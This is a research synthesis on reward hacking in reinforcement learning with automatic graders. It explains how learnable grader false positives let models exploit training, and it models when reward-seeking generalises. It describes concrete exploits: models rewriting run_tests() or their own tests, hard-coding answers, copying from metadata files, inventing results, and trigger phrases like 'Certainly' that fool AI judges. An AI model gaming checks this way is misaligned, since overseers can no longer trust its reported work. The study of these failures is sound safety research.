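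Widely used algorithms probably fall somewhere between the two growth rules. Many RLVR experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which computes an attempt's training signal by subtracting the group's average score on the same task and dividing by the spread of the group's scores. In a group of 64, a lone success has a signal of about 7.9, while each success has a signal of 1 if half the group passes. A lone success on a very hard task is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, whether it came from an exploit or from honest work.

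### The exploit has to be tried

Training can strengthen only behavior the model tries. *Checking the Checkers* therefore treats a grader's consistent false positive as exploitable only if the policy can produce outputs that trigger it.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how long exploits take to spread in 325 reinforcement learning runs with small Qwen models on LeetCode programming problems. In one of their two environments, the prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would judge the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that approved any solution. They recorded the first training step at which at least half the attempts were hacks.

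Models became mostly hackers sooner when they made more attempts per problem, as one would expect if chance discovery matters. But the rate of hacking before training did not determine the timing, and some models that hacked more at the start took substantially longer. In the other environment, the prompt displayed example tests. Early on, sloppy programs that passed only those tests were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. That fits a model in which the size of the gap matters more than the starting share, though the rarer hacks may also have spread more easily from one problem to another.

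Hacking also came earlier when training moved from easy problems to difficult ones than it did with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the difficult problems late in training, when correct attempts are too rare to compete with the hacks. They used a simulator of training to choose orderings that delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones, with the same problems and loophole.

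Models can also carry over exploits from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a small amount of cheating in the fine-tuning examples is enough to start hacking, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. *Checking the Checkers* describes six models fine-tuned on data in which 1.2% of examples contained hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others hacked little or not at all. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a dispute over whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking or merely inherits it. In the simple growth model, fine-tuning sets the starting share of hacking and the grader sets the gap, so inheritance and amplification are separate quantities.

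An exploit can also fail at first and succeed later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models that could rewrite their own tests. The models tried to rewrite them early on and failed, went back to solving problems honestly for a while, and then returned to rewriting tests successfully. The exploit's pass rate started below the threshold set by honest work and later rose above it. *Checking the Checkers* notes that this rebound happens most readily when honest work earns little reward.

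An exploit can also persist because the model has not explored alternatives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid-world games for language models, found that capable models settled on a rewarding shortcut before they tried the safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning then had no examples of the safe behaviour to strengthen.

### Runs in which hacking barely grew

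The clearest case of an exploit failing to spread comes from *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, hoping that models would learn to hack so that it could study the behavior. Each kind had its own vulnerable grader, alongside a secure grader that checked whether the program really worked, and each problem contained a hint from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit. The group trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with many variants of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

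Hacking was measured as the vulnerable grader's score minus the secure grader's. In the run shown, this difference grew a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the supposed hacks were honest programs with bugs that the vulnerable grader missed.

The slow runs may have been slow because the models rarely tried the exploits, rather than because they couldn't find them. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A model that rarely exploits its grader gives training little to reinforce. This comparison only suggests an explanation, though, because the slow runs used smaller Qwen models.

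If the starting share matters, developers would want to know it before an exploit becomes common. In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate it without waiting for rare exploits to appear. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and used it to write openings that leaned towards an exploit. They started the original model's reasoning with these openings and counted how often an exploit followed, weighting each result by how likely the original model was to have written that opening itself.

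Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated the exploit rate at 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The estimates were too low because most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint.

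The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. After the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit became common from the ten in which it did not. This was an easy test, since eight of those ten came from models that had received no exploit training. The study also used fine-tuning on exploits throughout, so it is unclear whether the method would predict outcomes in reinforcement learning.

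### Task difficulty and training history in finished models

If low honest pass rates favour exploits in training, trained models might also exploit more when a task gets harder. Thaman (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each task takes several steps with software tools, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and can be solved honestly. An agent can also cheat, for example by copying answers from a metadata file or inventing results for a step it skipped.

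Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, and successful honest attempts took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard version. OpenAI's o3 went from exploiting at a rate of 11.8% on the standard version to 19.6% on the hard one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from none to 1.8%. The second increase could be chance on its own, but all 13 models exploited more on the hard version.

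Thaman concludes that models exploit when honest work becomes complicated enough relative to the shortcut, and says the available exploits are the same in the hard versions. They may not be quite the same, because the hard versions also contain more decoy files, which the paper elsewhere lists among the information that a hardened environment should hide. Exploiting also rose sharply in chains of five steps, where agents first had to produce something that the grader would check against data hidden from them. When an agent cannot check its own work, honest effort looks less likely to succeed, which would lower the threshold for exploiting, as difficulty does.

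The benchmark also compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers then refined mostly on example answers, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. They completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%), so a large difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

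The difference is impressively large, but some of the smaller figures are hard to reconcile with the study's design. A rate of 0.4% on one family of tasks requires more than 200 scored attempts, but the paper describes fewer than 100 for each model on each task family. Thaman acknowledges that the two models also differ in more than the presence of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family. Neither model's training record shows which graders rewarded exploits or how often, so we cannot tell from the comparison how large a selection gap was needed to produce the difference.

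## Does it matter whether a grader's errors are random or consistent?

Two graders might each pass 10% of wrong answers. One passes them at random. The other passes every wrong answer that opens with the word "Certainly", which one in ten happens to do. The graders have the same error rate on a fixed set of answers, but they affect training very differently, because a model can learn to write "Certainly" but can't learn which wrong answers the random grader will pass.

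### Splitting an error into two parts

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) splits an AI judge's error on a given answer into two parts. The systematic part is the judge's average error over many gradings of that answer. The rest varies from one grading to the next. Averaging several independent gradings reduces this variation but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

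Suppose a judge scores two answers between 0 and 1. A careful answer deserves 0.6, and the judge gives it 0.6 on average. A padded answer deserves 0.4, but the judge overrates length and gives it 0.7 on average. Individual gradings scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, averaging has these effects:

| Gradings averaged | Fluctuation in each score | Systematic error on the padded answer | Chance that the padded answer scores higher |
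|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.30 | over 99.9% |

Averaging makes this judge more reliably wrong. Without the bias towards length, the same averaging would have made it more reliably right.

Real judges can make very consistent errors. Feng and colleagues tested three AI judges that compared answers to factual questions with a list of accepted answers. On average, the judges marked correct answers 0.16 to 0.20 below full marks, yet two gradings of the same answer differed by only about 0.02. If a pass-or-fail judge had an independent 20% chance of rejecting a correct answer each time it graded one, two gradings would disagree on 32% of correct answers. Almost all of the error was therefore systematic, mostly because the lists of accepted answers were incomplete.

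A repeatable error is exploitable only if the policy can learn to produce the output that triggers it. Otherwise, it affects training like a random error.

### Why random errors shrink the gap without reversing it

Let a be the probability that a grader passes a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. Suppose both are fixed, whatever the answer looks like. If a behaviour produces correct answers with probability q, the grader passes it with probability

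q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q

Subtracting one behaviour's pass rate from another's cancels the first a, leaving the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, J.

If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, J is 0.6. Honest work that is correct half the time passes 50% of the time, and sloppy work that is correct 10% of the time passes 26% of the time. The true gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.24, but honest work stays ahead. A behaviour that never solves the task passes at the rate a, which is the lowest possible pass rate as long as J is positive. In the simple growth model of the previous section, the better behaviour still takes over, but it takes 1/J times as long, or about 1.7 times here. The grader favours wrong answers only when a and b add up to more than 1.

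*Checking the Checkers* describes a more careful analysis by Rad and colleagues that reaches the same result. Their experiments on code generation broadly agreed, but the type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, a model that scored 20.8 with a clean grader scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### How a learnable false positive creates a new best policy

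With the "Certainly" grader, a policy that always opens with that word passes every time, even if its arithmetic is wrong, while an honest policy that solves half the problems passes half the time. The policy with the highest reward may therefore solve none of the problems.

As training makes the word more common, the share of wrong answers that pass climbs from 10% towards 100%.

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so if every attempt passes, the learning signal disappears and the model stops improving at the real task. If the rewarded habit also gets in the way of solving problems, accuracy falls while the reward stays perfect.

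A systematic false negative has a milder effect. If a grader rejects all correct answers in a certain format, the model can learn to avoid that format, but it still has to solve the problem to get any reward.

### Planting triggers in a correct grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors of their choice to a correct grader. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew whether an answer was right. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 problems with four attempts at each.

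The table shows the percentage of attempts that gave the right answer on 500 fresh problems after training.

| Grader's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
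| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors barely hurt Qwen, even when the grader passed half of all wrong answers. OLMo lost up to 13.5 points within 500 steps, so "delay" slightly understates the effect. But systematic false positives did far more damage to both models.

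With the approximate-answer error, almost every attempt passed by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned a whole style of answer with each word. With "Certainly", they started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The same pattern appeared when the main experiments were repeated with three random seeds, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

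To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage. This is how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger are, according to the correct grader. They then trained OLMo separately on about 60 three-token phrases, each of which already appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

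| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with good arithmetic became universal and held accuracy at a plateau. Two phrases went with bad arithmetic. The more frequent one took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one did no visible harm because ordinary correct answers displaced it before it could spread. This is some evidence that rarity protects against exploits, a point on which the two growth rules in the previous section differed.

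Across the tests, the grader's starting error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models finished. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were somewhat too low or somewhat too high, and the researchers halved this range so that only errors on one side passed. The new grader made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models finished worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range consistently pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

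At the other extreme, a grader that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 100%, and training still recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that got its answers past the language detector. Both still had to get the sum right to earn reward. If a grader rejected everything from some domain, though, the model would have no way around it and would learn nothing there.

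An exploit also has to work reliably. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and trained almost normally. Honest attempts at this task eventually pass more than 85% of the time, so a trigger that works half the time is the worse strategy by the end of training. Early on, when only about a fifth of honest attempts passed, the trigger was the better strategy, but honest attempts presumably improved faster than use of the trigger spread.

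Some error patterns were hard to trigger. When the grader passed wrong answers only if their length fell in a certain range, the share of wrong answers that passed mostly stayed below 30%, and training was slower but otherwise normal. The effect also depended on what the model already tended to write. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word had no effect on it. But the same model collapsed with most versions of the approximate-answer error, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and had no incentive to improve.

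### Random errors in coding tasks

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, mainly because they studied a different kind of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, each with three tests, and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, there was some probability that they would flip every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, and they made a new random draw each time the model returned to that problem.

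Scores in two late evaluations on 90 other problems averaged 0.890 when the grader made no errors. The average stayed within one point of that at flip rates up to 20% and was two points lower at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses, of nearly three points at 20%. Performance fell sharply at higher flip rates, with the best score reached in training dropping from 0.900 with no errors to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%.

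These findings follow from how GRPO works. Flipping all the results for a problem exactly reverses each attempt's training signal. At a flip rate of 20%, the model gets the correct signal 80% of the time and the reversed one 20% of the time, so the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the original. At 50%, the average should be zero. The model still improved on its untrained score of 0.487 at that rate because the researchers also penalised answers without a code block, and never flipped that penalty.

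Errors that hit attempts one at a time did more harm than errors that hit a whole group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 when flipping the whole group, 0.864 when flipping the results of individual attempts, and 0.854 when flipping individual tests. Independent flips can scramble the order of attempts within a group, which whole-group flips never do. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

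Redrawing the errors each time leaves no pattern for a model to learn, so the experiment could not have produced an exploit. Plesner and colleagues make no claim about persistent biases. They came closest to testing them when they replaced the tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. This would be expected if the model was learning to exploit the judge, but with only one run per judge, it could have other causes.

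### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If random errors shrink the gap by a known factor, a developer can try to correct for this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so.

The backward correction replaces the observed reward r (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. On average, the model gets exactly the reward that a perfect grader would have given. But when the error rates are high, the denominator gets close to zero and individual rewards vary widely.

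The forward correction needs only b, the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers. It gives a pass a weight of b and a fail a weight of b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then average zero, and wrong ones average −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and leaves correct ones alone, so the model still improves, but more slowly. To estimate b during training, the researchers sent about 10% of the rejected answers to a small AI model and counted how many rejections it overturned. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group, because it would cancel them.

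With random errors added to the rewards (a = 0.1, b = 0.2), both corrections brought small models close to the results of clean training on six mathematics benchmarks. With a real rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, combining the forward correction with the overturned rejections raised four models' average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 31.6% to 33.7%.

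Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. Their grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and passed 20% of wrong answers in every format. Uncorrected training left the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 17.6%, below the 20.3% it scored before training, while the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. So the method can still work when some of its assumptions don't hold. But only the false negatives varied with format, and a formula determined each verdict in a way the model could not plausibly predict.

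The "Certainly" grader shows why the method fails against learnable false positives. It passes every correct answer, so b = 0, and it passes 10% of wrong answers, so a = 0.1. The backward correction turns a pass into 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and a fail into −0.1 / 0.9 ≈ −0.11. The corrected reward averages zero over all wrong answers, as it should, but a wrong answer that opens with "Certainly" still gets 1, the same as a correct one. Re-estimating the rates as the habit spreads makes this worse. At a = 0.9, a pass is still worth 1 but a fail is worth −9, so a wrong answer that leaves the word out is penalized more heavily.

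The proof behind the correction assumes that, among equally correct answers, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to anything the model does. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues show that when this is false, an extra term remains, which is the covariance between the grader's mistakes and the direction in which each answer pushes the model. The correction can't remove this term, whatever pair of overall error rates it uses, because the term depends on which answers the grader gets wrong. They advise combining the correction with a more robust grader in such cases.

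### What errors real graders make

*Checking the Checkers* collects published error rates for the automatic graders used in RLVR. For some graders, both kinds of error are known:

| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| AI judge on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
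| Weak AI judge with a medical rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak AI judge with a science rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Checkers that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually in an unexpected notation or format. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but reworded answers. These checkers can also accept wrong answers in a pattern that a model could learn. One set-up accepted any answer that was off by one whenever the true value was 10,000 or more.

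Test suites mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The tests in MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, passed 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. An attacker who could keep trying found a passing but known-incorrect fix for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. But when AI models wrote extra tests to fill such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the official solution.

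AI judges tend to be too lenient, and their mistakes are often easy to trigger. Adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got wrong answers past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Nearly all the rates above come from fixed sets of answers, so they correspond to the "Certainly" grader's 10% rate before training.

### Structure, rate and the exceptions

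*Checking the Checkers* concludes from its 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapses in performance, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Random errors mostly slow learning. Consistent errors that the model cannot trigger either reduce accuracy somewhat or have little effect.

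The conclusion also holds for graders whose faults were not introduced on purpose. When researchers trained a model against an AI judge that stock openings could fool, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. By contrast, the MBPP tests, which pass some wrong answers, raised one model's training reward by 8.37 points and changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. Wrong answers that passed did not become more common over 800 steps.

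One exception is when the amount of training is fixed. A model that learns at 60% of the normal speed needs longer to reach the same point, and developers usually stop on schedule. Another is when the training algorithm penalizes drifting from the starting model, as many do. With this penalty, longer training may not help at all.

A two-outcome example shows why. If the penalty has weight β, the model settles where the log-odds of a correct answer equal their starting value plus J / β. With β = 0.25, a model that starts out correct 20% of the time ends up correct 93% of the time with a perfect grader (J = 1), but only 65% of the time when J is 0.5. A weaker penalty makes the difference much smaller. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used both a penalty of this kind and a fixed budget, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.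 The experiments also left out a standard safeguard on the size of updates, which may explain some of that loss, since restoring it recovered about 6 points.

### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreements between studies arise because they tested different kinds of errors. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive, but their wrong answer keys came from the model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction did not help even when it used the true error rates. Rewarding a model for mistakes it already tends to make does more harm than scrambling its rewards.

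Other results do not fit the theory as easily. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers have offered several explanations, including that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from a newer competition.

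It is also unsettled which errors developers should work hardest to avoid. *Checking the Checkers* contrasts advice to maximise J with advice to focus on avoiding false positives, which it attributes to Plesner and colleagues. But Plesner and colleagues disclaim any general preference between the two types of error. When they tested unequal error rates, swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates left the training signal essentially unchanged, so the test could not show which type was worse.

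All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematics. None of the studies tested graders for long tasks with software tools, where frontier models do much of their hacking. A more capable model would probably find triggers that a small one never finds, as the instruction-tuned Qwen never found "python". It would also solve more problems honestly, so it would have less to gain from an exploit. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect is larger.

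## When would many separate grader errors teach one general policy?

Most of the experiments with planted errors trained a model on one kind of task with one faulty grader. Developers train frontier models on many environments at once, and each grader may have a different error. In the arithmetic experiments, writing the word "python" earned reward on every problem, so the models learned to write it. If one environment rewarded that word, another rewarded flattery and a third rewarded a hard-coded answer, a model might learn three unrelated tricks, or it might learn to look for whatever the current grader rewards.

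A general policy can come from correlated errors, which many graders share, or from idiosyncratic errors, each confined to one environment, if the same skill would uncover them. These two cases favour different policies.

### Shared, inferable and hidden errors

Suppose a model trains in many environments, and honest work earns an average reward of 0.50 in each. Every grader has one bias. A trick that fits the bias adds 0.20 to the reward, a trick that doesn't fit subtracts 0.02, and working out what a grader rewards subtracts 0.01.

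AI judges tend to favour wordy answers, as do some human annotators. If every grader overrates long answers, the model can always write long answers and earn 0.70 everywhere, without knowing that graders exist. Working out each grader's bias would lead to the same long answers and earn 0.69, so training wouldn't favour it. ChatGPT's goblins were probably a habit of this sort.

Now suppose there are ten different biases, each in a tenth of the environments, and the context reveals which one applies. For example, one environment shows the model its test file, another includes the marking rubric in the instructions, and a third mentions that a non-specialist will rate the answer. A model that always exploits the same bias now succeeds in only one environment in ten and earns about 0.50, no better than a model that does the task honestly. A model that uses the context to choose which bias to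 exploit earns 0.69 in every environment.

In the remaining case, the errors differ and nothing in the context reveals them. A mathematics problem with a wrong answer key looks like one with a correct key. A model that sees such a problem often enough can learn to give the key's wrong answer, but this doesn't help it with the next problem. Trying to work out the grader's bias earns 0.49, because the effort is wasted.

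The table shows what each policy would earn in an environment it has not trained on.

| Graders' errors | Honest work | One fixed habit | Tricks memorised for each environment | Working out the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Different, but the context reveals them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Different and hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

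A general policy of tracking the grader can develop without correlated errors. If the graders all make the same error, a habit of exploiting that error is a simpler solution. Tracking the grader has the advantage when the errors differ but the same skill can be used to find them.

Some evidence suggests that models acquire this skill in training. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without special prompting. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to rely more on hints about reward than on direct instructions during reinforcement learning. Neither observation shows that a variety of grader errors was the cause.

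The table leaves out the environments the model has already trained on, where memorised tricks earn 0.70 in all three cases, slightly more than working out the grader. Training therefore favours the general skill only if it has some other advantage, which could be how quickly it spreads.

### Why training might favour the general skill

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that, in reinforcement learning, a model with only local habits does badly whenever it meets a new environment. If the model also has a weak tendency to look for what would score well, and can find it, that tendency earns reward where the habits don't, and the update strengthens it each time this happens. The essay compares this with how language models learn general patterns of text, since a pattern that helps with many texts gets more updates than one that helps with a single text.

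The essay also gives reasons a model might learn several narrow motives instead. Developers might use only a few kinds of reward, such as one reward model plus test cases, and a model could get the maximum score with one narrow motive for each kind. Narrow habits are also faster because the model can skip reasoning about the grader. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

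How many environments would it take, then, for the general skill to win?

### A toy model of the race

*Physics of RL*, a post on when reinforcement learning should produce reward-seeking, tries to answer this with a small mathematical model. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, or not. Each environment then has three numbers between 0 and 1:

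- p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking.
- s is the reward-seeking skill, or the average reward of those attempts.
- l is the local skill, or the average reward of all other attempts.

The expected reward in the environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Local skill means everything the model does without thinking about reward, including honest work and fixed tricks. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and earn 0.6, and the rest earn 0.2, the expected reward is 0.204.

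Training changes all three numbers. Each skill improves in proportion to how many attempts use it, and both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. One natural way to write this is to let training push the log-odds of each number in the direction that raises expected reward:

rate of change for p = a × p(1 − p) × (s − l)

rate of change for s = b × p × s(1 − s)

rate of change for l = c × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

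The constants a, b and c, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast the model can learn each thing. The equation for p is the slower of the two growth rules discussed earlier for a single environment. Under this rule, a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to each update.

Reward-seeking usually starts out rare, so the local skill gets nearly all the practice. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a higher reward and spreads before the local skill catches up, or if it starts with the same reward but improves quickly enough to pull ahead.

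Adding environments changes the race if learning transfers between them. Suppose an update that makes reward-seeking more common in one environment also makes it more common in every other environment, by a fraction k of the original change. With N identical environments, the constant a effectively becomes

a × (1 + (N − 1)k)

If local skills don't transfer, c stays the same. Every environment then reinforces reward-seeking, while each local skill has to develop in its own environment alone. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking dominates after training once the number of environments reaches a threshold called the critical diversity.

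### How the critical diversity depends on the starting point

The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments it takes for training to teach it as a general policy. In the simulations, a plot of critical diversity against starting propensity is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 throughout the race, the local skill starts at 0.2, a and c are both 1, and k is 0.5. While reward-seeking is rare, the local skill rises at its own pace. The local skill's disadvantage, added up over time until it catches up, is about 1.86, which is the total advantage reward-seeking gets in one environment. With N environments, transfer multiplies that advantage by 1 + (N − 1) × 0.5.

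Reward-seeking needs a total push of roughly one divided by its starting share to grow from a small share to half of all attempts. For a starting share of 1 in 100, the exact figure is 108. Transfer therefore has to multiply the advantage by 58 (108 divided by 1.86), which takes about 115 environments. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares and for the faster of the two growth rules.

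| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed, slower rule | Environments needed, faster rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 115 | about 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,090 | about 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,800 | about 9 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer requires about ten times as many environments under the slower rule, which gives the straight line, but only two or three more environments under the faster rule. The inputs are invented, so the individual numbers mean little. Still, the gap between the columns is a good reason not to use the model for forecasting.

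Developers can influence the starting share before reinforcement learning begins. Another simple model, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, also has a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the strategies an AI tries first can determine the solution it ends up with.

Training on more environments does not always increase reward-seeking. If reward-seeking attempts initially earn less than other attempts, training makes them less common, and transfer spreads that decline across environments unless the model's reward-seeking skill improves very quickly.

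The effect of adding environments depends on which of the three kinds of grader error is present. If all the graders share a bias, a habit that exploits it is a local skill that transfers to every environment. Then c also grows with N, and adding environments gives reward-seeking little or no extra advantage. If the errors differ and the context reveals them, reward-seeking starts with a higher reward in every environment and local tricks transfer poorly, so adding environments favors reward-seeking, as the model predicts. If the errors are hidden, reasoning about the grader earns no extra reward, and adding environments only makes that reasoning disappear sooner.

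Real environments are not identical, so the post also includes simulations in which environments are points in a space and transfer weakens with distance. The simulations use either four or a hundred dimensions, and the starting propensities, skills and learnabilities vary at random. The pattern is similar as long as reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Distances in each space are rescaled to make the results comparable, so the slopes of the lines are informative but the number of environments is not.

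### What the model leaves out

One commenter objected that the post's model puts no penalty on skill. Adding one could favour either reward-seeking or local skills. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, one general skill can replace many local ones, and training should favour it however rare it is at first. But an AI trying to satisfy the tests in a coding task still has to know how to program. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, the penalty applies to both, and the AI may do better to keep improving the local skill.

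The post's author accepts that the two skills are probably not separate. In the model, getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts in which the AI does think about it, which is unrealistic. The author expects that linking the skills would make reward-seeking more likely to win, because reward-seeking attempts would benefit from everything learned in ordinary attempts. That is plausible if the model has no penalty for effort. If it has one, the result depends on whether what reward-seeking adds is greater than the penalty, the same comparison as in the earlier inequality for grader-tracking.

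The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as the skill that generalises across environments, but rejected this because arithmetic generalises too. This is probably the more damaging objection, because the equations aren't specific to reward and would describe any skill that transfers widely, such as reading instructions carefully or checking one's work. Diverse training should strengthen those skills as well. If honest competence transfers as well as reasoning about graders does, adding environments speeds up the learning of both, and the argument that training favours reward-seeking has to rest on the extra reward from grader errors.

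Another commenter suspected that narrow motives might be easier to learn from because they draw attention to the strategies that work best in a particular setting. Local skills would then improve faster, and the critical diversity would rise.

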